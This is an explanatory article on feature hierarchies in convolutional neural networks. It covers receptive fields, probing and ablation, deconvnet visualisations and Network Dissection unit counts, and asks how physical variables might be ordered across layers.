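# Feature Hierarchies in Convolutional Networks and the Search for Physical Properties in Deeper Layers

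## Convolutional layers and what a feature hierarchy means

A convolutional neural network processes images, or other data laid out on a grid, by sliding small learned filters across them. Its layers are stacked, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. In an image classifier, the last layer scores each possible category. These networks became the standard tool of computer vision in the 2010s, and researchers also train them on scientific data such as simulated fluid flow.

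Convolutional networks are usually described as learning a hierarchy of features. In a *Nature* review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) write that the first layer typically represents edges at particular orientations and places, and the second detects motifs, which are small arrangements of edges. The third may assemble motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of parts. Layer-by-layer pictures from 2013 had already illustrated this hierarchy. The account combines several claims that need different evidence, and separating them requires some knowledge of what a layer computes.

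### What one layer computes

The table shows how a single layer processes a row of nine brightness values. The filter has two weights, −1 and +1, so at each position it outputs the right-hand pixel minus the left-hand one.

| Stage | Values |
|---|---|
| Pixels | 2 2 2 9 9 9 9 2 2 |
| After the filter (−1, +1) | 0 0 7 0 0 0 −7 0 |
| After the rectifier | 0 0 7 0 0 0 0 0 |
| After max pooling in pairs | 0 7 0 0 |

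The filter gives 0 where the row is flat, 7 where dark turns to bright, and −7 where bright turns back to dark, so it is a crude edge detector. In a real network, the designer chooses only the filter's size, and training sets its weights.

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position of its input. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), which introduced AlexNet, describes each hidden neuron as applying the same localised linear filter to its input. A neuron connected to every pixel of a 100 × 100 image needs 10,000 weights, while a 5 × 5 filter needs 25 whatever the size of the image. Filters for images span two spatial dimensions and all the channels of the previous layer, where a channel, or unit, is the map of outputs that one filter produces. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given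 image and position. A feature is the property of the input to which a unit, or a direction in the layer's activations (a weighted combination of units), responds.

The rectifier, or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. This removes the falling edge from this unit's output, so detecting it requires a second unit with the weights reversed. Without a nonlinear step like this, depth would gain nothing, because any stack of pure convolutions is equivalent to a single convolution. For example, applying the filter (−1, +1) twice is the same as applying the filter (1, −2, 1) once.

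Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window, here each pair. If the bright bar moves one pixel to the right, the pooled row is still 0 7 0 0; if it moves two, the 7 moves one place to the right. Pooling therefore tolerates some small shifts but loses the exact position. It also halves the length of the row that the next layer receives.

A second layer can combine edges. If we leave out pooling for simplicity, a second-layer unit can have a weight of 1 on both the rising-edge unit and the falling-edge unit four positions further right, and a constant of −7. The sum is then 7 for the bar in the table and 0 where only one of the two edges is present. At this level of contrast, the unit detects bright bars four pixels wide.

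### How the receptive field grows

The bar unit depends on four pixels spread over a stretch of six, while each edge unit depends on just two neighbouring ones. The region of the input that can affect a given activation is its receptive field, and Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its size for any chain of layers. Suppose layer *l* has a kernel (a filter or pooling window) of width $k_l$ and a stride of $s_l$, the number of places the kernel moves between one output and the next. Neighbouring inputs to layer *l* then lie $s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{l-1}$ pixels apart in the original image. The kernel reaches across $k_l - 1$ of those gaps, so the layer widens the receptive field by $k_l - 1$ times the spacing. Starting from a single pixel and adding up over all *L* layers gives

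$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here is the sum for two 3 × 3 convolutions, a 2 × 2 pooling with stride 2 and another 3 × 3 convolution.

| Layer | Kernel width | Stride | Spacing of inputs (pixels) | Pixels added | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

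The last convolution has the same kernel size as the first but widens the receptive field by twice as many pixels, because pooling has left its inputs two pixels apart. This effect compounds in full-sized networks. Araujo and colleagues report a receptive field 195 pixels wide for the final feature map of AlexNet and 483 pixels wide for that of ResNet-50, a 2015 network with shortcut connections around its layers. ResNet-50 takes images 224 pixels wide, so its last units can in principle draw on the whole image.

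This arithmetic limits the size of the pattern a unit can detect. A unit with a ten-pixel field cannot respond to a thirty-pixel wheel as a whole, so a wheel detector must be in a deeper layer. But a deep unit need not detect wheels. A filter with a 1 at its centre and zeros elsewhere passes its input on unchanged, so a unit at the top of a stack of such filters would have a very large theoretical receptive field but output the brightness of only one pixel. A unit with a wide field could also measure average colour or a repeating texture, which can span a large area without being abstract.

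The nominal field also overstates what a unit responds to. Pixels near the centre reach the unit by more routes than pixels at the rim. Through two convolutions of width 3, for example, the five pixels have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2016) shows that the pixels' influence has a Gaussian distribution and that the effective field occupies only a fraction of the theoretical one. Across well-known networks, classification accuracy rises roughly logarithmically with the size of the receptive field. However, those networks also differ in depth, width and much else, and Araujo and colleagues only conjecture that a large field is necessary, while stating explicitly that it is not sufficient.

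### From the cat's visual cortex to AlexNet

The idea of simple detectors feeding more elaborate ones comes from neurophysiology. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from 303 cells in anaesthetised cats while projecting spots, slits and edges of light onto a screen. They classed 233 as simple cells. A simple cell had excitatory and inhibitory regions separated by straight boundaries, and it responded best to a line or edge at one orientation and position. The remaining 70, the complex cells, were also selective for orientation, but the line's position within the receptive field mattered much less.

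Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell receives its input from a set of simple cells that share an orientation and have slightly staggered positions. They inferred these connections from the cells' responses, and from the finding that cells with the same preferred orientation sit together in columns. They had not traced the connections, and they called the scheme tentative. They also noticed that the complex cells were in one sense less selective than the simple cells that supposedly fed them, a finding that later accounts of increasingly specific detectors tend to leave out.

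*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) turned the scheme into a working network. It alternates layers of "S-cells", which detect a feature through learned weights, with layers of "C-cells", which respond when any of a group of neighbouring S-cells for the same feature responds. These layers closely resemble convolution and pooling, and all the S-cells for one feature share their weights. Receptive fields grow with depth until each cell in the last layer covers the whole 16 × 16 input. Fukushima trained the network without labels on the digits 0 to 4, showing each digit twenty times at varying positions. Afterwards, each digit excited exactly one cell in the last layer, wherever the digit appeared. The network also learned ten digits, but only with careful tuning.

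To explain the mechanism, Fukushima describes a cell for the letter "A" that receives signals from detectors for the apex and two other fragments of the letter, and that stops responding if their arrangement changes too much. He offers this small example of the edges-to-parts-to-objects hierarchy as something that might form, not as an observed result. He also concedes that the biological hierarchy "does not hold in its original form", since some complex cells receive direct input from the relay station between the eye and the cortex, but he kept it as a picture of the main flow of information.

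Later networks kept this layout and changed the training. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. It learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs by backpropagation, which adjusts the weights of all layers together to reduce the error in the final label. In 2012 it won the ImageNet contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, beating the runner-up by more than ten percentage points. The intermediate layers had no targets of their own during training, so experiments have to test whether they form a hierarchy, and of what kind.

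### Readable, built from, used

Suppose someone reports that a network detects wheels in its fourth layer and cars in its sixth. The weakest interpretation is that a simple trained readout can recover each property from that layer's activations. The evidence for this is a readout that succeeds on images it was not trained on.

A stronger reading is that the car detector is built from the wheel detector, meaning that identifiable weights compute the car detector's output from the wheel detector's. This is easy to establish for the toy bar unit, because its two weights and its constant are the whole mechanism. In a trained network, one has to inspect the weights between the layers and also check that the earlier units respond to what their labels suggest. Finding that wheels are readable at layer four and cars at layer six is not enough, because the network could compute the two along separate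 routes.

The third claim is that the network uses the feature, so that removing or changing it alters the output in the expected way. If the next layer gave the bar unit a weight of zero, bars would still be readable and the network would still build them from edges, but they would not affect the output. Only an intervention can establish use. The most common is ablation, in which the experimenter removes or suppresses part of the network, for example by setting a unit's activations to zero, and measures what changes.

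### What probes measure

Most evidence about depth comes from probes, small models that predict a property from the activations of one frozen layer. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes. These compute softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the vector of activations, to convert a weighted sum of activations for each class into probabilities. Fitting the probe adjusts only *W* and *b*. In ResNet-50, the probes' error in classifying photographs was 0.99 on the raw pixels, 0.94 after the first block of layers, 0.76 after the seventh and 0.31 after the sixteenth and last. The error fell at every step except one, where it rose very slightly.

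The later layers arrange information about the category so that a weighted sum can extract it. They can't hold more of this information than the pixels do, because each block receives the image only through the blocks before it. "Readable" therefore always means readable by a probe of a certain power. A sufficiently large probe on the raw pixels would itself be an image classifier.

Some of the improvement does not come from learning. Alain and Bengio put probes into a small network for handwritten digits before any training, and the error fell from 8% to 2% using only the network's random features. A probe's score therefore means little without the corresponding scores for the raw input and for an untrained copy of the network. It can also be unclear whether a high score comes from structure in the layer or from the probe's own capacity to fit the target, which *Probing the Latent World*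 (2026) calls the attribution problem.

Evidence has gone against a common belief, recorded by Belinkov (2021) in *Probing Classifiers*, that linear probes pick out the features a network uses because the probes are so limited. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the network's task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that such information may be left over from earlier processing.

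*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) gives the clearest demonstration in vision. Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in an image. This kind of network divides the image into patches and keeps a vector of activations for each patch, plus a summary vector from which it makes its prediction. They probed these vectors for the count and, separately, replaced them with the corresponding vectors from another image, a method called activation patching. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those patches' vectors didn't change the prediction. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the same patches, but swapping their vectors could change the prediction from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. The counting task is artificial, but it shows that a probe can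 miss information that affects the prediction and detect information that doesn't.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain one way a linear probe goes wrong. If we split the activations into uncorrelated directions, ordinary least squares gives each direction a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its variance. Where the activations hardly vary, the divisor is close to zero, so a slight accidental correlation produces a huge weight. The usual remedy, ridge regression, penalises large weights, which in effect adds a constant to the divisor.

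They trained both the unpenalised probe and the ridge probe to predict the birth years of named people from activations in Llama-2-7B, a language model. The unpenalised probe had the lower prediction error, 0.067 against 0.25. They then replaced one person's activation along each probe's direction with another person's, and compared the decade the model predicted with the second person's decade of birth. Swapping along the unpenalised probe's direction left the squared error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention, while swapping along the ridge probe's direction reduced it to 7.1. The algebra does not depend on the type of network, so it also applies to a probe for velocity in a convolutional layer.

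Ablation also has weaknesses. Removing a feature may change nothing because another unit duplicates it, and setting activations to zero can push later layers into a state that no real image produces, so the output changes for reasons unrelated to what the feature represents. Ablating a control group of features helps with the second problem. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) ablated features related to a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of outputs. For comparison, ablating groups of the same size that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random groups flipped 1%.

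### What a hierarchy in physical data could mean

For photographs, most people roughly expect edges to come first in the hierarchy, then wheels, then cars. The order is less obvious for a map of a turbulent flow or a film of colliding balls. The candidate features are physical variables, which are quantities of the system that produced the data, such as speed, energy or magnetisation. They can be ranked in at least three ways.

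A feature hierarchy can be ordered by spatial scale, with small eddies in early layers and large ones in later layers. Receptive fields grow with depth, which pushes every convolutional network toward this ordering whatever its training data. The ordering is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned any physics.

Physical properties can also be ranked by derivation, with position first, then velocity, then kinetic energy. Velocity is the difference between two positions divided by the time between them, so if a linear probe can read an object's position in two successive frames precisely enough, a linear probe on the same layer can also read its velocity, even if the network never computes it. The same argument doesn't apply to kinetic energy, because it depends on the square of velocity. Showing that a network derives energy from velocity would require analyzing its weights, or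 changing its representation of velocity and finding that its representation of energy shifts accordingly.

A hierarchy could also run from objects to their interactions, with earlier layers representing individual bodies and later layers representing the contacts, collisions and forces between them. These rankings can conflict. For example, the magnetisation of a grid of spins (tiny magnets that point up or down) ranks last by scale because it depends on every site, but first by derivation because it is just the average of the input.

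Work on video models comes closest to testing for such an order. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) placed probes at about 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the depth of several models to predict whether the events in a clip were physically possible. The signal was generally weakest in early layers and most accessible at intermediate to late depth. They note that probing measures whether information can be decoded, not whether the model uses it. The probes also tested only one judgement, whether events were possible. Ranking position, velocity and contact by depth would require a separate probe for each, and testing whether the model builds one from another would also require an intervention.

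## Projecting activations back to pixels in an ImageNet network

The layer-by-layer pictures that illustrated the hierarchy come from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). Anyone can inspect a first-layer filter by displaying its weights as a small colour image. Deeper filters are harder to inspect because their weights apply to the outputs of other units rather than to pixels. Zeiler and Fergus therefore traced individual deep activations back to the part of the image that caused them.

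### The network and the projection

The network is a modified AlexNet with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 units in its five convolutional layers. Layers 6 and 7 are fully connected. Training it on the ImageNet photographs for 70 epochs (passes through the data) took about twelve days on one graphics card.

To examine an activation, they run the network on an image, set every other activation in that layer to zero, and send the remaining number back towards the pixels through a "deconvnet". This reverses the layers one at a time, in three steps:

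1. **Unpooling.** On the way up, the procedure records where the largest value in each max-pooling window was, and these records are the "switches". On the way down, it returns each value to its recorded place and fills the rest of the window with zeros.
2. **Rectifying.** It applies the rectifier to the result.
3. **Filtering.** It applies the layer's own filters in transposed form: it multiplies each value by the filter's weights and adds the results to the positions that the filter originally covered.

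The same three steps then repeat for the layer below, down to the pixels. Applied to the earlier example of a bright bar and the filter (−1, +1), they give:

| Stage | Values |
|---|---|
| Pooled row with one activation kept | 0 7 0 0 |
| After unpooling | 0 0 7 0 0 0 0 0 |
| After rectifying | 0 0 7 0 0 0 0 0 |
| After the transposed filter | 0 0 −7 7 0 0 0 0 0 |

The result shows a dark-to-bright edge between the third and fourth pixels and omits the rest of the bar, which this unit does not respond to. The pooled row alone leaves two possible positions for the edge, and the switch identifies the correct one.

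*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) shows that, except at the rectifier, the deconvnet procedure is equivalent to computing the gradient of the activation, which is how much the activation would change if each pixel changed slightly. At the rectifier, the gradient calculation passes a value down only where the unit was active on the forward pass, while the deconvnet passes down any positive value. Zeiler and Fergus mention in the 2014 conference version of their paper that they also tried the gradient's rule and got much less clear pictures.

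### What appeared in each layer

Zeiler and Fergus randomly selected units and took each unit's nine strongest activations across the validation images. They projected each activation back to pixels separately and placed the matching image patches beside the projections.

| Layer | What the projections showed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Edges and colours, visible in the filters themselves |
| 2 | Corners and other combinations of edges and colours |
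| 3 | Similar textures, such as mesh patterns, and text |
| 4 | Patterns closer to particular categories, such as dog faces and birds' legs |
| 5 | Whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs |

For one unit in layer 5, the nine patches seemed to have little in common. The projections showed the grass in the background of each patch and left out the objects in front. This is the paper's best argument for projecting activations instead of just looking at the top images. The example also fits the hierarchy rather badly, because grass is more like a texture than an object, yet the unit is in the same layer as units that respond to whole dogs.

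The pictures also revealed two problems in the original AlexNet. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between, and moving those filters four pixels at a time caused artefacts in the second layer. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11 to 7 pixels wide and the stride from 4 to 2. The share of validation images whose correct category was missing from the network's five best guesses fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

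The layer at which a feature appears depends partly on such design choices. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained an ImageNet network without pooling, and the usual striped edge filters appeared only in its third layer.

### The order in which layers settled

Zeiler and Fergus also projected each unit's strongest activation at eight points during training. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, while the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50. This is a rough measure, since a projection can change abruptly when a different training image starts to produce the unit's strongest activation.

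Later work with better measures mostly supports this. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) compared each layer during training with its final state by finding the directions in the two sets of activations that correlate best. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, layers generally settled from the bottom up, except for the very top ones. The researchers could also stop training the lower layers early, one after another, without losing accuracy. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) reports only slight changes in the first-layer filters of an 18-layer network between epoch 13 and epoch 1,000.

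We would expect this order if later features are built from earlier ones, but it could have other causes. *Which Layer is Learning Faster?* (2023) attributes the faster convergence of shallow layers to flatter minima. Near a solution, the error is less sensitive to these layers' weights, so their gradients are steadier. This explanation does not depend on later features, such as wheels and cars, being built from earlier ones.

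### Moving, turning and covering the image

To test invariance, Zeiler and Fergus shifted, scaled and rotated five images and measured how much the activations in layers 1 and 7 changed. Small transformations had a large effect in layer 1 and a much smaller one in layer 7, where the effect grew roughly in proportion to the shift or change of scale. The predicted probability of the correct category was stable under shifting and scaling but generally not under rotation, except for an entertainment centre, which looks similar when turned. Some of the network's tolerance may come from the training images, which included shifted crops and mirror images of each photograph but no rotated copies.

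In the occlusion tests, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across each of three photographs and recorded the probability of the correct category, the most probable category, and the total activity of the layer 5 unit that had responded most strongly to the uncovered image.

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest unit responded to the dog's face. Covering the face reduced both the unit's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". In a photograph labelled "car wheel", the strongest unit responded to text on the car, but the classification was most sensitive to the wheel. In a third photograph, the strongest unit responded to faces, while the classification depended on an Afghan hound.

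These tests show that the classifier was not relying only on the background. They also show that the strongest unit responded to roughly the region shown in its projection, which is why Zeiler and Fergus treat the tests as validation of the projections. But covering pixels affects every unit that receives them, so the tests can't show which units the network used to classify the image. The car and hound examples suggest that the strongest unit is a poor guide to which ones it used.

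### Matching parts across five dogs

Nothing in the network explicitly matches an eye in one photograph with an eye in another. To see whether it does so implicitly, Zeiler and Fergus took five frontal photographs of dogs and covered the same part of the face in each. For image *i*, let $x_i^l$ be the activations of layer *l* for the original and $\tilde{x}_i^l$ those for the covered version. The effect of covering is $\epsilon_i^l = x_i^l - \tilde{x}_i^l$, and the score compares its signs across all pairs of dogs:

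$$\Delta_l = \sum_{i \neq j} \mathcal{H}\big(\operatorname{sign}(\epsilon_i^l),\ \operatorname{sign}(\epsilon_j^l)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the Hamming distance, the number of places in which two lists differ. Signs of (+, +, −) for one dog and (+, −, −) for another give a distance of 1. A low score means that covering the part changes the activations in a consistent way. The published scores are averages:

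| Covered region | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

Zeiler and Fergus conclude that layer 5 establishes some correspondence between parts. They suggest that the difference almost disappears at layer 7 because the upper layers are separating breeds.

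Five photographs make only ten pairs. The result also has another possible explanation. Layer 5 still has a coarse spatial grid, so if the eyes are in about the same place in all five photographs, covering them changes activations at the same grid positions, even if no unit detects eyes. Random regions control for this only if they too are in the same place in every photograph, and the paper doesn't specify that they were. The layer 7 scores fit this explanation at least as well as the one about breeds. Layer 7 has no grid, and the gap closed mainly because the random score fell, while the eye scores hardly moved. But scores from different layers are not strictly comparable. The conference version of the paper omits both this test and the invariance test.

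Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014) give better evidence about parts in a larger study, *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* They used photographs of twenty kinds of object with marked points, such as a cat's left eye, and trained linear classifiers to name a point from the activations of a network almost identical to AlexNet. Mean accuracy was 20, 47, 54, 56 and 54% for convolutional layers 1 to 5. Accuracy peaked at layer 4 but rose only modestly after layer 2, and SIFT, a hand-designed description of local image patches, reached 51% at its best setting.

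### How much of a picture comes from the unit

The deconvnet's pictures depend on the original photograph as well as on the unit, because the switches come from that photograph. According to *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), the switches and the starting activation seem to be the only sources of information about the image in the projection. Springenberg and colleagues found that without switches, the deconvnet produced recognisable patterns for the first three layers of their network but failed for higher ones. They explain that each deep unit responds to many different images, so no single pattern represents it.

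To test this, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, kept the switches from one photograph but replaced the most active unit, first with a randomly chosen one and then with a random mixture of all the units. The pictures barely changed, especially in the deeper layers. So a different layer 5 unit projected through the same switches might also have given a picture of grass. Zeiler and Fergus don't report that comparison, and they don't cover the grass to see whether the unit's activity falls. However, Mahendran and Vedaldi used the standard AlexNet because they could not obtain Zeiler and Fergus's modified version, and their pictures were less sharp than the originals.

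*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why even a network with random weights can produce a convincing picture. If a random filter responds positively to a patch of the image, its weights must slightly resemble the pattern in that patch. Adding up many such filters cancels their random differences and leaves the patch. The deconvnet computes roughly this sum, because max pooling mostly selects positive responses and the rectifier removes negative contributions on the way back to the pixels.

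In experiments by Nie and colleagues, a 16-layer network with random weights reproduced the fine detail of a photograph of a cat. A trained network's pictures kept only the patches that its filters respond to, but they hardly depended on which category's score the researchers projected. When the researchers altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network misclassified it, the deconvnet picture stayed almost the same.

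So the fine detail of a deep projection is weak evidence about the unit. The nine top images don't depend on the projection, so they are still some evidence of what excites the unit. Long and colleagues also described the deeper layers similarly without using switches. They replaced each small patch of a photograph with patches that had similar activations. In deeper layers, they found that a cat's eyes were replaced with eyes of other colours and shapes, and its fur with the fur of other animals.

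Top images are also limited, because nine examples show only the extreme of a unit's range. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, watched the units of a similar network respond to live video and photographs. One layer 5 unit had only dog faces among its nine strongest images, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket. Neither the top images nor their projections contained flowers, though images synthesised to excite the unit partly revealed them. A random selection of units also doesn't show how common such clear detectors are, so later studies counted them.

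### Which of the three claims the evidence supports

The paper's strongest evidence is for the claim that information can be read from a layer's activations. It comes from a less famous experiment, in which Zeiler and Fergus trained linear classifiers on each layer's activations to sort photographs from two other collections, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256.

| Layer | Caltech-101 accuracy | Caltech-256 accuracy |
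|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| 4 | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 86.2% | 65.6% |
| 7 | 85.5% | 71.7% |

These classifiers are effectively probes, and they show that object categories become easier to decode in deeper layers. They don't measure how easily textures or parts can be decoded at each layer. They also lack the comparison with untrained layers that Alain and Bengio later showed to be important.

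The evidence on whether the network uses these features is indirect. Besides the occlusion tests, Zeiler and Fergus removed whole layers from their copy of AlexNet. The top-5 error rose from 18.1% to 22.1% without layers 3 and 4, to 22.4% without layers 6 and 7, and to 50.1% without all four. However, they retrained each reduced network from scratch, so the remaining layers could learn to compensate. The experiment therefore shows that depth helps a network learn the task, but it doesn't show that a trained network uses its texture or dog-face units.

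Zeiler and Fergus list compositionality among the properties their pictures show, but they did not trace weights from one unit to another. The dog-face unit in layer 4 might combine detectors for eyes and noses in layer 3, or patches of fur texture and colour. The pictures are compatible with both.

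## Counting units that match named textures, parts and objects

A person still has to decide what the pictures of a unit show. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, 2014) had crowdworkers inspect the units of a network that classifies photographs by scene, such as kitchen or coast. Some units responded to particular objects, although the training labels named only scenes. But inspecting units by hand is slow, and larger networks have thousands of them. Two later studies compared units with labels that people had already drawn on images, so the matches could be counted.

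### Scoring a unit against labelled pixels

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) combined several labelled image collections into one dataset called Broden. Its labels cover 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, while most others mark individual pixels. A pixel on the leg of a black cat, for example, has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".

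The method scores each unit by how well its strongest activations outline a concept:

1. It runs every image through the network and finds the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the set.
2. It enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image and highlights the pixels above the threshold.
3. It compares the highlighted pixels with the pixels labelled for each concept.
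4. It gives the unit the label of the best-matching concept, provided that the match scores above 0.04.

The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels that unit *k* highlights in image *x*, and $L_c(x)$ is the set labelled with concept *c*. The sums run over the images that have labels of the same category as *c*. The score is 1 if the two sets coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. Bau and colleagues rate a whole layer by how many different concepts its units match, which they call the number of unique detectors.

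Suppose the whole set has just 20,000 pixels, of which 160 show lamps. Each unit highlights 0.5% of the pixels, or 100.

| Highlighted pixels that fall on lamps | Pixels in either set | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 180 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 220 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 250 | 0.04 |
| 1 (about the number expected by chance) | 259 | 0.004 |

The cut-off is lenient, because a unit can reach it with nine-tenths of its highlighted pixels outside the lamps, but it is still about ten times the score expected by chance. A unit can also match a concept well and score low, because the score depends partly on how much area the concept covers. For example, if sky covers 2,000 of the 20,000 pixels, a unit whose 100 highlighted pixels all fall on sky scores only 100/2,000, or 0.05.

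Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The activation threshold matters more. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, describes one unit that matches paintings and another that matches horses at the 0.5% threshold. At looser thresholds, the best label for both is the colour brown. A label therefore describes a unit's strongest responses and may not fit its weaker ones.

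### Which concepts appear at which layer

Bau and colleagues dissected AlexNet after training it on Places205, a set of 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories. Colours and textures dominated the matches in layers 1 and 2, and more objects and parts appeared in layer 5. The longer version gives counts based on descriptions that people wrote for the same units:

| Type of description | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
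|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Units with an accepted description | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

As the usual account predicts, colours fall from 63% of the described units in layer 1 to 6% in layer 5, while objects rise from 4% to 59%. But parts and objects both become common in layer 3, whereas the usual account puts parts first, and there are never more than 17 part units. Some of this may be due to wording, since a person who sees nine dog faces may write "dog" instead of "dog's face".

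Results from a deeper network give slight support to the idea that parts come before objects. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) dissected VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, using labels from a segmentation model instead of hand-drawn ones. From the eleventh layer to the thirteenth, the number of different parts fell from its peak of 25 to 22, while the number of object classes rose from 28 to 51. The drop in parts is small, and counts like these can't show that the object units are built from the part units.

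To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images with highlighted patches for each AlexNet unit tested, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. The test covered only units for which raters had already accepted a human description.

| Share of labels accepted | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
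| Assigned by Network Dissection | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The automatic labels were worst in layer 1. Broden has no category for edges, so the method can only label an edge detector with a colour or texture that happens to contain such edges. Similar mismatches occurred in higher layers. For example, people described one layer 4 unit as responding to windows, but the method labelled it "chequered".

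The concepts that units match also depend on the training task. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba counted the object detectors in the last convolutional layer of networks trained to recognise either objects (ImageNet) or scenes (Places).

| Network and training set | Object detectors | Different objects |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, objects | 49 | 21 |
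| AlexNet, scenes | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet, objects | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet, scenes | 774 | 84 |

Training on scenes produced detectors for a wider range of objects. Bau and colleagues suggest this is because a scene consists of several objects, so detecting the objects helps a network recognise the scene. Dogs were the most frequent match after training on ImageNet, while water (in AlexNet) and aeroplanes (in ResNet) were the most frequent after training on scenes. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had many texture detectors and almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input contained no colour. The order from simple to complex appears in several networks, but what a network's top layers detect depends on its training task.

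### Layer 5 during training

To see whether units in layer 5 respond to textures before they respond to objects, Bau and colleagues dissected that layer of the scene-trained AlexNet at many points during training. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through the data. They found no sign that units turned into texture or material detectors first, even though lower layers generally settle before higher ones, as the previous section described.

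Individual units did change their labels. Two units matched roads before one came to match cars and the other aeroplanes. On the project's web page, Bau, Zhou and colleagues describe a general shift from low-level patterns, or visually simple concepts such as roads, to more complex ones such as cars. This shift is compatible with the absence of a texture stage, because Broden counts a road as an object. But a road often looks like a plain grey surface, and a unit that responds to such surfaces could reasonably be called a texture detector, so the absence of a texture stage depends partly on how Broden classifies its concepts.

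### Rotating the axes of a layer

Each of the 256 units in layer 5 is one axis of the layer's activation space. An earlier study had found that random directions in activation space were just as interpretable as single units. If that were right, a label such as "lamp detector" would mean little, since almost any direction would have some label.

Bau and colleagues tested this with a random rotation *Q*, a 256 × 256 matrix that turns the axes but preserves lengths and angles. They dissected the rotated activations *Qf*(*x*) instead of the original *f*(*x*).

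Suppose two units produce activations of (4, 0) for a lamp and (0, 4) for a dog. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes these to (2.8, −2.8) for the lamp and (2.8, 2.8) for the dog. The first number is now the same for both, so it cannot distinguish a lamp from a dog on its own, although the pair of numbers still can. In layer 5, each rotated axis mixes all 256 units.

The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The number also fell when the researchers repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on ImageNet and on a larger set of scenes.

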